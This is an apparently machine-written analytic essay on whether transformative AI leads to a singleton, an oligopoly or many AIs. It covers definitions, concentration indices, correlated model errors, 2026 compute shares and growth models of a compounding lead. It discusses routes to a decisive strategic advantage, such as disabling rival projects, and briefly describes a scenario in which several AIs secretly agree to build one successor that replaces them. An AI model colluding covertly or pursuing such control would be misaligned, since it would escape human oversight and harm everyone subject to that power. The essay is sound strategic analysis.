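# One, few or many: singleton, oligopoly and multipolar futures for transformative AI

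## What do a singleton, an oligopoly and a diluted population of AIs mean?

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence capable enough to change economies and governments about as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree about how many independent powers it would leave in the world. One possibility is a single agency in control of everything, usually called a singleton. Another is an oligopoly of AIs, in which a small number of distinct AI powers compete and each is large enough that the others must react to it. A third is a diluted population, with so many AIs that no single one noticeably changes conditions for the rest.

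The three scenarios call for different methods of study as well as leading to different outcomes. Someone who expects a singleton mostly wants to know what it will value, while someone who expects three rivals has to think about threats, treaties and bluffs, and someone who expects a billion AIs has to ask which kinds will multiply. These questions belong to different bodies of theory, and a conclusion from one seldom applies to another without further argument.

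### The singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, and applied it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. The note, published in a journal in 2006, is a write-up of informal remarks from 2002, so the idea is much older than the AI systems to which people now apply it.

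A singleton is defined relative to a domain. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to threaten or thwart, and a human mind uploaded to a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. Two other examples have no ruler. In one, every sufficiently advanced individual and culture comes to accept fundamentally the same values, and those values and everyone who holds them together count as the agency. In the other, a moral code spreads because its followers give preferential treatment to fellow followers. Once enough agents have joined, the holdouts benefit from joining too, provided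 that monitoring and enforcement are feasible. The result is a singleton if the code is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society.

Converging values are the weaker of these two cases. Agreement on values does not obviously provide the first power, the ability to stop threats, because a newcomer with different values might still appear and somebody would have to deal with it. The moral code, by contrast, includes monitoring and enforcement.

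A singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom imagines a machine that its inhabitants would hardly notice, which enforces a few background conditions such as security and perhaps even deliberately increases diversity. Billions of AIs could trade, quarrel and go bankrupt within a singleton, as long as some agency above them could stop any of them from overturning the order. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, but Bostrom weighs this against the danger of making all of civilisation depend on a single order. In 2005, he thought intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually.

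This definition remains in use, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives a condensed version. But "singleton" also has a looser, commercial sense. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) applies it to the belief that one company would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, price out its competitors and sell access to everyone else. Such a company would be a monopolist, still subject to courts, tax offices and, in the last resort, armies, whereas a singleton in Bostrom's sense has no power above it. According to the same paper, no private company has ever been permitted to govern a technology with both civilian and military uses on its own terms. If so, a company could win the whole market for AGI and remain well short of supremacy.

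### Decisive strategic advantage, and "multipolar"

Most accounts of how an AI singleton would arise involve a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead in technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination. Other writers have tried to define it more exactly. Koichi Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses the more concrete test of whether AI systems can undermine nuclear deterrence, for instance through much better missile defence or by hacking military sites. A state that had neutralised its rivals' missiles would pass the Centre's test but could still fail Takahashi's if the rivals could retaliate in another way, such as by sabotaging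 its power grid.

The advantage needed to dominate the world also changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require far more than the ability to destroy.

A decisive advantage is a position that one actor holds, while a singleton is a type of world order, and either can exist without the other. States could found a world republic by treaty even if none of them could have conquered the rest. An actor with a decisive advantage could choose not to use it and leave its rivals in place.

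Worlds without a singleton are commonly called "multipolar", a word with two meanings. Scholars of international relations call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on whether it has one, two or more than two centres of power. But people also use "multipolar" for anything that is not unipolar, as the EA Forum's entry on polarity (2021) notes, and writers on AI tend to follow this wider usage. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, for example, defines such a scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. That definition covers both a standoff between two superintelligences and an economy of ten billion small AIs.

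### Few against many

In a January 2026 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes "AI monotheism", in which one ultimate AGI controls everything, from "AI polytheism", in which many AIs of varying but roughly comparable power coexist, either stably or at least for a long time. Millidge divides polytheism into two forms. In an AI oligopoly, a small number of distinct AIs compete in a semi-stable balance. In a "fully diluted" world, the number of AIs is close to infinite, and they interact in an organised market economy or in a harsher struggle in which their population grows to the limit of resources. Millidge treats these forms as regions of a scale running from systems that game theory can model directly to systems that require the large-population tools of economics and evolution.

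Millidge says most discussion of AI has assumed monotheism. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) makes the same complaint, including about forecasters who try to date the arrival of "the" first AGI as though there would be only one. Millidge adds that economists who write about life after AGI tend to assume polytheism, since under a singleton people would own things only for as long as it let them. That is true of a machine ruler but less clearly true of singletons in general, because Bostrom's definition also includes a world republic with courts and property law, where ownership would mean roughly what it means in most countries now. The two vocabularies also differ on a billion AIs that all obeyed a self-enforcing moral code, which would be polytheism to Millidge and a singleton to Bostrom.

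Millidge makes the claim about models in one sentence, without deriving it, in an essay he labels highly speculative. A simple case makes the claim easier to judge.

Suppose three sellers split a market of three million units a month equally. Each charges 10 per unit, has costs of 6 per unit and so earns 4 million. If one seller cuts its price to 9, it takes half a million sales from each rival that stays at 10. If both rivals stay at 10, the cheaper seller sells two million units at a margin of 3 and earns 6 million, while each rival's profit falls to 2 million, a loss no firm would overlook. If both rivals match the cut, each seller is back to a million units and earns 3 million. So whether the cut raises the first seller's profit depends on how two particular competitors respond, and they in turn have to guess what the first seller is planning.

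This calls for a game-theoretic model, in which each identified player chooses based on what particular other players will do. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If the sellers choose once, simultaneously, between prices of 9 and 10, the equilibrium is for all three to charge 9, because a seller who alone charged 10 would lose every customer. Each would earn more if all three charged 10, but that is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could raise its profit from 4 million to 6 million by undercutting the others.

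Some games have no equilibrium when players can't randomise. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* describes a game in which two players each choose a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they choose, one player would do better by switching. John Nash proved that, under certain restrictions, every game has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise. In the coin game's equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time.

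Now suppose the same market has a million sellers, each selling three units. One cuts its price to 9 and doubles its sales to six. The other 999,999 sellers each lose about three millionths of a unit. None of them will notice, so the seller who cut the price has no reason to consider whether they will retaliate. Modelling every seller's beliefs about the others would be unmanageable and pointless. A population model, which tracks the average price or the share of sellers at each price and has every seller respond to that, makes more sense. If sellers at 9 do better, their share grows, because others copy them or because sellers with higher prices go out of business. Models of evolution work in much the same way, with reproduction in place of profit.

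The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (1964) that no individual's influence, however small, is mathematically negligible while the number of traders is finite. He therefore replaced the list of traders with a continuum, like the points on a line. Market totals then become integrals, and changing the integrand at a single point does not change the integral, so a lone trader has no effect. He defended this as the same sort of approximation that physicists make when they treat a fluid as continuous although it consists of molecules.

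Aumann recommended a mixed model for markets where some participants, such as General Motors, are not anonymous. In this model, a few traders count individually and the rest form a continuum. He was writing about the exchange of goods, so applying the point to AI is an analogy, but it suggests that Millidge's scale from few to many leaves something out. A world could have three giant AI powers and a billion small AIs operating in the gaps between them. The number of AIs would place that world at the diluted end of the scale, but a population model alone would miss the three actors that matter most.

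### Other ways to sort the same futures

Takahashi's paper, which first appeared in Japanese in 2018, sorts futures by what limits machine intelligence and hardly considers the number of AIs. In the singleton scenario, an agent improves itself as if there were no upper limit, until it holds a decisive strategic advantage. In the multipolar scenario, such an advantage is technically possible, but something else, such as a treaty, stops progress before anyone gains it. In the ecosystem scenario, performance reaches a ceiling before anyone can gain that advantage, and people end up depending on a web of interdependent agents that they can no more switch off than the internet or the power grid. In the upper-bound scenario, machines never learn to operate without human instructions. Takahashi grants that one could view the multipolar scenario as an ecosystem of superintelligences in which a decisive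 advantage is within reach.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, count people as well as AI systems. They study delegation, in which humans hand tasks to AI systems, and label each arrangement with the number of humans first: single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi. They expect that a single/single arrangement with a powerful AI would not last long, because outsiders would want a share of control, the creators might disagree over how to use the system, its owners could profit by selling copies, and other research groups would try to reproduce it.

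In a third scheme, from the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) place five scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development. They admit in *Advanced AI* that neither axis is precisely defined. The web version, *The future of AI*, defines "centralised" as one dominant actor and "decentralised" as several competing ones. The "Big AI" scenario, in which a handful of American firms dominate, fits neither label well. The axes also simplify the team's method. The team began with nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations, discarded the implausible or irrelevant combinations and grouped the rest. One of the questions is whether some developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. Concentration here therefore refers to companies and governments and the size of their lead, regardless of how many AIs they run. The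 Centre chose not to assign probabilities to the scenarios.

Applying each scheme to three invented worlds brings out the differences.

| Scheme | One AI runs the world for an elected parliament | Three rival states with one AI each | Ten million AIs with ten million owners and no leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Singleton | No singleton | No singleton, unless a shared code or shared values bind them |
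| Millidge | Monotheism | Oligopoly | Fully diluted |
| Takahashi | Singleton, if the AI holds a decisive advantage | Multipolar or ecosystem, depending on whether a decisive advantage is possible | Multipolar or ecosystem, on the same test |
| Critch and Krueger | Multi/single, or single/single if the parliament acts as one | Multi/multi | Multi/multi |
| Centre for Future Generations | Centralised | Decentralised | Decentralised |

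Only Millidge's scheme reliably separates the second world from the third, and the price cut had very different effects in those two worlds.

Whether a world has one, few or many AIs depends on what counts as a single actor. Critch and Krueger treat an institution as a single stakeholder when it is organised and internally aligned enough for an AI system to model it as one person, but they leave open how to tell when that is so. The question is harder for AI systems because software is easy to copy. In the Centre's "Take-off" scenario, tens of thousands of agents inside one company, which collectively calls them Pantheon, design experiments and debate research directions together. An observer could count one developer, one collective mind or tens of thousands of AIs. For strategy, it makes sense to count whatever makes decisions as a unit. Copies that follow a common plan are a single opponent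 to a rival, however many there are, while copies whose owners set them against one another are separate actors even if their code is identical. The count can also change by agreement. In one ending of the scenario, several AIs with clashing goals secretly agree to build a single successor that will pursue a weighted compromise among their aims and eventually replace them all.

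## How can a world's place on the scale be measured, and where is AI in 2026?

Counting actors can badly misplace a world on Millidge's scale from few to many. Suppose one AI power controls 60% of the world's computing power and forty others control 1% each. Counting would put this world, with its 41 actors, near the "many" end of the scale, even though one actor has more computing power than all the others combined.

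### The effective number of actors

Economists who study market concentration face the same problem, since a market with a hundred firms may still belong mostly to one of them. Their usual remedy is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

Here s₁ is the first actor's share of the relevant resource, written as a fraction, and N is the number of actors. H equals 1 when one actor has everything and approaches zero when a great many actors each have a tiny share. If the resource is computing power, H is the probability that two units picked at random belong to the same actor. Antitrust agencies write shares as percentages, so their index runs up to 10,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

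The effective number of actors is 1/H. Ten actors with a tenth each have an H of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and an effective number of ten. In the lopsided world, H is 0.36 + 40 × 0.0001 = 0.364, so the effective number is about 2.7. The forty small actors together add only 0.004 to H. The antitrust threshold of 1,800 corresponds to about 5.6 effective firms.

Different distributions can have the same effective number, though, so it helps to know the largest share as well. Two actors with 42% each and two more with 8% each also have an effective number of 2.7, but in that world the others could combine to outweigh any single actor, which is impossible when one actor has 60%. The index also depends on which resource the shares measure, since an actor with a third of the chips may have a tenth of the revenue.

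### What counts as one actor?

The index needs a list of actors, and for AI that list is often harder to draw up than the actors' shares. If anything that decides as a unit counts as one actor, a million copies of one model could be one actor or a million, depending on who directs them. But even copies with separate owners would tend to make the same mistakes. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, notes that agents with the same base model and prompt often share systematic errors, which can wipe out the gain from pooling their answers.

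Statisticians have a formula for cases that fall between one and a million. Leslie Kish worked it out in the 1960s for surveys in which people from the same cluster, such as a village, give similar answers. Suppose each agent's behaviour varies with variance v, and any two agents have correlation r. If the agents were independent, their quirks would cancel out and the average of N agents would have variance v/N. With correlation, the variance of the average is larger, (v/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r), because each agent also varies together with N − 1 others. Setting this equal to v/M, the variance for M independent agents, gives the effective number of independent actors:

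M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

M equals N when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. For values in between, M can never exceed 1/r, however many agents there are. A million copies with r = 0.5 count as about two. Ten copies already count as 1.8, so the other 999,990 add very little. Population models rely on individual quirks cancelling out, but here they hardly cancel, and the average of the million is about as erratic as the average of two independent agents.

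The million-copy result assumes that r stays the same as the population, N, grows. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) lets r shrink as cN^(−β). The effective number still has a ceiling if β is zero, but it keeps growing, roughly as N^β/c, if β is between zero and one. With c = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a million agents would count as about 63.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to thirty language-model agents. On a multiple-choice test of difficult university subjects, copies of one small model agreed so closely, with a correlation of about 0.97, that thirty of them debating produced no more variety than one. On arithmetic word problems, the effective number of distinct answers in teams of thirty approached six when agents revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's, but stalled at about 1.8 when they debated. However, much of the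 extra variety without debate came from different wrong answers. When they looked only at whether each agent was right or wrong, every condition hit a ceiling. Mixing three model families was the only change they tried that got past the ceiling for answer variety.

Agents that share or merge weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, are also hard to count. If two firms download the same model and pool what their copies learn, the copies will stay similar, but each firm still directs its own. A full merger, in which two agents become one decision-maker, is easier to count, and enough such mergers would lead to a singleton. If the two agents had shares a and b, their merger raises H by 2ab. For example, merging two of ten equal actors raises H from 0.10 to 0.12 and lowers the effective number from 10 to 8.3.

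Separate agents with the same values can be allies or rivals, depending on what those values refer to. Two agents that both want to cure malaria will tend to support each other even if they never communicate. If each instead wants to enrich its own owner, they still have the same values in one sense, but they compete, like the three sellers in the price war. Bostrom's singleton by converging values requires agents that want the same outcome, as in the malaria example.

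The correlation formula can't distinguish these cases by itself, because it measures how far behaviour averages out, not whether anyone is in conflict. Two copies of a model might argue opposite sides of a lawsuit and share every misconception about the law. Their errors would then have a correlation near 1, while their aims would have a correlation near −1. At exactly −1 the two cancel out and the formula breaks down.

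Size and similarity fit into a single expression. If actors have unequal shares with concentration H, and each pair has correlation r, the same variance argument gives an effective number of

1 / (H + r(1 − H))

This reduces to 1/H when r is zero, and to the copies formula when all shares are equal.

### How alike are today's models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that companies train separately also fail in different ways. It uses three datasets. The first contains the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, taken from a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face. The second contains the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions, taken from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For the third, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

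Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On Helm the average was 60%, against 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face it was 42%, against about 13%. Every pair on Hugging Face agreed more often than random choice would predict, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models with the same architecture on Hugging Face, where the data included it. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after allowing for shared company and architecture.

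The formula takes a correlation, so the 60% agreement rate has to be converted first. A rough way to do this is to assume that when two models are both wrong, their errors share a cause with probability r, and otherwise each picks a wrong answer at random. On Helm, agreement is then r + (1 − r)/3, which makes r about 0.4 and the ceiling 2.5 effective models. The Hugging Face figures give an r of about 0.34 and a ceiling of 3. Both ceilings are probably too low, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and even unrelated models would often pick the same one.

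For the résumés, Kim and colleagues measured correlation directly by comparing how far each model's rating departed from a human's. Two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65, which would make 20 models worth 1.5 independent ones. This correlation is likely to be exaggerated too, because if the human rater made a mistake, every model that got it right would seem to err in the same direction.

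A simulation with the same résumés gives a higher effective number of models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a model it had chosen at random. If 20 firms decided independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. In the simulation, around 20% got none, which is what five or six independent firms would produce. The effective number of models thus depends on which outcome is measured, even within one study.

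*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied Kish's formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people per item. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with roughly 94% for independent judges of the same quality. People were not independent either, but on three datasets they were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

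In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models sorted software packages by whether they involved cryptography, and the figure was even lower, at about 1.6. It was calculated from the models' answers, not their errors, so it also counted correct agreement as dependence.

The better evidence therefore suggests that a large and varied group of language models is equivalent to two or three independent ones, at least on test questions. The models studied are old by the standards of late 2026, but the finding that better models make more similar errors gives little reason to expect newer ones to diverge. It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to decisions about power. Rival AIs with shared blind spots could misread a crisis in the same way and still act against each other because their instructions are opposed.

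### The layers of the AI industry

AI's place on the scale in 2026 depends on which layer is measured. The table gives the effective number of actors at several layers. Most of these numbers are based on estimated shares.

| Layer | Date of figures | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of the most advanced chip-printing machines | 2026 | 100% | 1 |
| Designers of AI chips | End of 2025 | 55–75% (assumed) | 1.7 to 2.8 |
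| Countries, by performance of AI computing clusters | May 2025 | 75% | 1.7 |
| Companies, by AI chips owned | End of 2025 | 25% | 6 to 9 |
| Five leading developers, by computing power used | December 2025 | 28% | 4.5 |
| All users of AI computing power | End of 2025 | 11% | 18 to 31 |
| Eight AI firms, by revenue | August–October 2026 | about 45% | 2.4 |

**Chips.** Making the most advanced chips requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print circuits and are sold only by the Dutch company ASML. Chip design is a little less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's own chips, called TPUs, at almost 4 million "H100-equivalents", each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. That was about a fifth of the 20 million or so that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia supplied most of the rest, and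 the range in the table covers Nvidia shares from 55% to 75%. Google's share is probably growing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, TPU shipments by Google's partner Broadcom doubled in the third quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, while new computing capacity worldwide was doubling every nine months.

**Countries.** Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations describes the AI world as bipolar. His *The AI Balance of Power* puts the US share of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025 at about 75% and China's at 15%, which gives an effective number of about 1.7. American developers released 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese developers 15 and European developers three, which gives 1.8. Both numbers are below two because the United States is so far ahead of China.

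Ownership figures are more lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and anything they rent abroad. Smuggling may have brought in more than 100,000 chips in 2024, a small share of a world stock of millions. Chatham House, the British think tank, argued in 2026 that the industry may yet become multipolar as governments pay for home-grown alternatives and military AI. It expects smaller countries to do better at spreading AI and finding uses for it than at building the most advanced systems. A country could easily be important in those two areas and still have almost no weight in the table.

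By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth. The effective number of owners would be close to nine if Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had equal shares and all other owners were tiny, and closer to six if one of those three nearly matched Google.

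But a chip's owner often doesn't decide how it is used. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use, with these medians for December 2025: OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. That makes 4.5 effective developers, though within Epoch's uncertainty ranges the number could be as low as about 3.6 or as high as about 4.9. Some of the uncertainty comes from how use is defined. When Microsoft runs an OpenAI model for its own customers, either company could count as the user, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says such choices may shift a developer's figure by 10% to 25%.

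If these five companies handed their decisions to models as similar as Kohli's judges, the combined formula would give 1.9 instead of 4.5. But people still run the companies, and their rivalries are real, so 4.5 is the better figure for strategy.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five frontier labs together used less than half of the world's AI computing power, and the rest went to smaller developers, other kinds of AI and systems such as those that choose advertisements. If the world total was 16 million working H100-equivalents, the paper's reference estimate, and no user outside the five was larger than SpaceXAI, the effective number of users was between 18 and 31. The world looks fairly dispersed if ad-ranking systems belong in the same market as frontier models, and oligopolistic if they don't.

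Capacity may not stay this dispersed. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of working capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started at 20% and grew a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years. If the two held equal shares, there would be about three effective users worldwide.

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects this sooner. In an August 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were taking about a third of new computing capacity in 2026 and would take half by the end of 2027, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. He also named things that could stop them, including rising prices for computing power and safety rules that keep their best models off the market. November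 2026 data in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* are consistent with his forecast, with Anthropic's spending on computing growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

**Revenue.** Epoch AI (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, with Anthropic nearly level with OpenAI. In October, Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading firms together had about a tenth as much AI revenue as those two. These figures give 2.4 effective firms out of eight, but they omit Google and Meta, which earn much of their money from AI inside other products.

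**Open-weight models.** Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, so how far these models trail the best closed ones matters as much as any company's market share. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the lag at about four months on its general capability index in the first part of 2026. In cyber capabilities, the lag was six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as the best open model. A lag this short makes it hard for a few companies to keep any given capability to themselves. However, open weights add many more owners than distinct models, so a thousand firms that download GLM-5.3 would each have their own aims but share the model's blind spots.

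**Deployed agents.** By head count, agents are the layer nearest the diluted end of the scale. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dylan Patel, guessed that a gigawatt of computing power could sustain about a million AI office workers once models can do entire jobs, which they could not yet do. Dylan Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have more than five gigawatts by the end of 2026. If half of that ran agents, the two companies could host around five million such workers. These would count as two actors if grouped by the company that hosts them, but could count as millions if grouped by the customers who direct them. The studies of shared errors would suggest a count of two or three.

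### What unreleased models hide

Most of these figures describe chips, sales or public models. In August, Dylan Patel said that OpenAI and Anthropic were clearly not releasing their best work, and Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that both held internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Open-weight models therefore trail the true frontier by more than four to seven months, though outsiders can't measure how much more. Revenue could also be misleading, because a company that keeps its strongest model for its own research earns nothing from selling it, so its market share could shrink while its lead grew.

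## What decides whether an early lead becomes sole control?

Open-weight AI models trail the best public closed ones by about four months, and the frontier labs are probably closer to one another than that. Millidge argues that a lead of a few months could give one AI sole control only if, once AIs are improving themselves, capability doubles in much less time than the leader's head start over its nearest rival.

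### What a few months are worth

Suppose an actor's capability x grows according to

dx/dt = a·x^b

where a sets the overall speed and b sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. A rival follows exactly the same path three months later, so it always has the capability the leader had three months ago. The ratio between them is therefore 2^n, where n is the number of times the leader's capability doubled in those three months.

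If b equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's never changes. With a doubling time of six months, a three-month lead is half a doubling, which makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable. With a doubling time of two weeks, the same lead is six and a half doublings, or about 90 times. A thousandfold advantage would require a lead of ten doublings. The absolute gap grows in all these cases, because both actors keep growing.

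If b is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's falls towards 1. With b at one half, capability grows with the square of time. A leader one year in is 1.8 times as capable as a rival three months behind, but this falls to 1.1 times after five years. The absolute gap still widens as long as b is above zero.

If b is above 1, doublings get shorter and the ratio between leader and follower grows without limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) recounts a toy example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which b = 2. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. A year before the leader reaches that point, a three-month lead makes it only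 1.25 times as fast as the follower. A month before, it is 4 times as fast, and a day before, about 90 times.

A lead can grow explosively even if capability stays finite, as everyone expects it to. In another of Ord's examples, capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, capability would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is always finite. A developer with a three-month lead would be about 23 times as capable as its rival after one year and about 850 times as capable after two.

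All these ratios depend on how capability is measured. Ord points out that chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Measuring progress in Elo gives b = 0, while measuring it in odds gives b = 1. Ratios are easiest to interpret for efficiency, the amount of useful work a system gets out of each chip. A 90-fold lead in efficiency is roughly like owning 90 times as many chips.

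Ord also shows where b could come from in the case of efficiency. Economists often assume that research output rises with the number of researchers to some power p, which is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. They also assume that ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, at a rate q. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, a gain in efficiency also adds researchers. In that case b is 1 + p − q, so leads explode if p is larger than q.

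No one has measured p and q for fully automated research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues from preliminary evidence that software improvements alone could set off an explosion. Millidge leans toward the opposite view, partly because each equal step of improvement in language models requires doubling the training resources.

### How fast can the loop run?

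Improvement is continuous in the growth equation, but in practice an AI has to finish a round of research before its successor can start the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and proves that capability can't become infinite in finite time unless generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. If generation times have a fixed minimum, capability stays finite at every point in time, however much it improves each round.

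The time it takes to produce each new generation of AI also limits how much advantage a lead gives. Millidge puts the time to train a successor at three to six months, so a leader three months ahead would be at most one generation ahead. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Designing a successor to today's extreme-ultraviolet chip-printing machines, by contrast, could take decades.

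In Ord's sketch of a plausible intelligence explosion, growth speeds up as AIs take over the research, settles at a fast but steady exponential rate, then levels off at some ceiling. A rival following the same path three months behind the leader would reach the same ceiling three months later. Even a 90-fold advantage would therefore be temporary, and the leader would have to use it before the rival caught up.

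### From capability to control

A company with better AI software still has to run it on existing hardware. OpenAI used about 11% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If everyone else's chips ran software three months behind OpenAI's, a 1.4-fold lead in efficiency would give OpenAI about 15% of the world's AI output. A 90-fold lead would give it about 92% and reduce the effective number of actors to about 1.2. More chips wouldn't arrive in time to change these shares much, since new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

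A project that produced 92% of the world's AI output would still lack a decisive strategic advantage if others could resist it. The quick ways to gain that advantage involve disabling rival projects, and their success depends on whether attack or defence is easier at the time. In a close race, the defenders have AIs only a few months behind the attacker's and can prepare openly, while the attacker has to work in secret. Slower ways, such as building up wealth or political influence, are held back by the timing of elections and the time construction takes, which gives rivals a chance to catch up or combine against the leader.

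Millidge thinks these obstacles make a singleton unlikely, but gives no probability. The argument is strongest against a sudden takeover. It applies less to a leader who grows faster than everyone else for twenty years, the case that RAND, the American research organisation, has modelled.

### RAND's model of a compounding lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) examines when a temporary lead in AGI becomes permanent economic dominance. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening the gap and the follower can't restore the balance in time for it to matter. Sytsma leaves open whether the leader could turn this dominance into military or political control.

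The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. Income per person in each is

y = k^α · [X(1 + ηA)]^(1−α)

where k is capital per person, X is the quality of technology, A is the number of AI agents per human worker and η is the productivity of an agent relative to a human. Capital's share of income, α, is 0.3. AI agents can replace human workers completely.

The model then follows the gaps between the blocs, each written as the logarithm of the leader's value divided by the follower's. Δx is the gap in technology, Δz in deployment (the term 1 + ηA), Δh in hardware, Δk in capital and Δy in income:

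Δy = αΔk + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

dΔx/dt = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

In the second equation, the leader's technological advantage changes by itself at a rate λx and also grows as its developers learn how to improve AI by running it at scale. In the third, better technology leads to wider deployment, but a shortage of hardware limits it. In the fourth, the richer bloc spends part of its extra income on chips and data centres. Capital adjusts to productivity either at once or slowly, depending on the run.

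| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's initial advantages, per year | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Growth (positive) or decay (negative) of the technology gap by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Decay of the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Decay of the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Effect of better technology on deployment | 0 to 1 |
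| μ | Effect of higher income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | Drag from scarce hardware | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| η | Productivity of an AI agent relative to a human | 1 to 16 |

The sign of λx matters most. For two actors on the simple growth curve, λx would be roughly b − 1 times their current growth rate while the gap between them is small. This makes it positive when b is above 1, but copying by the follower lowers it.

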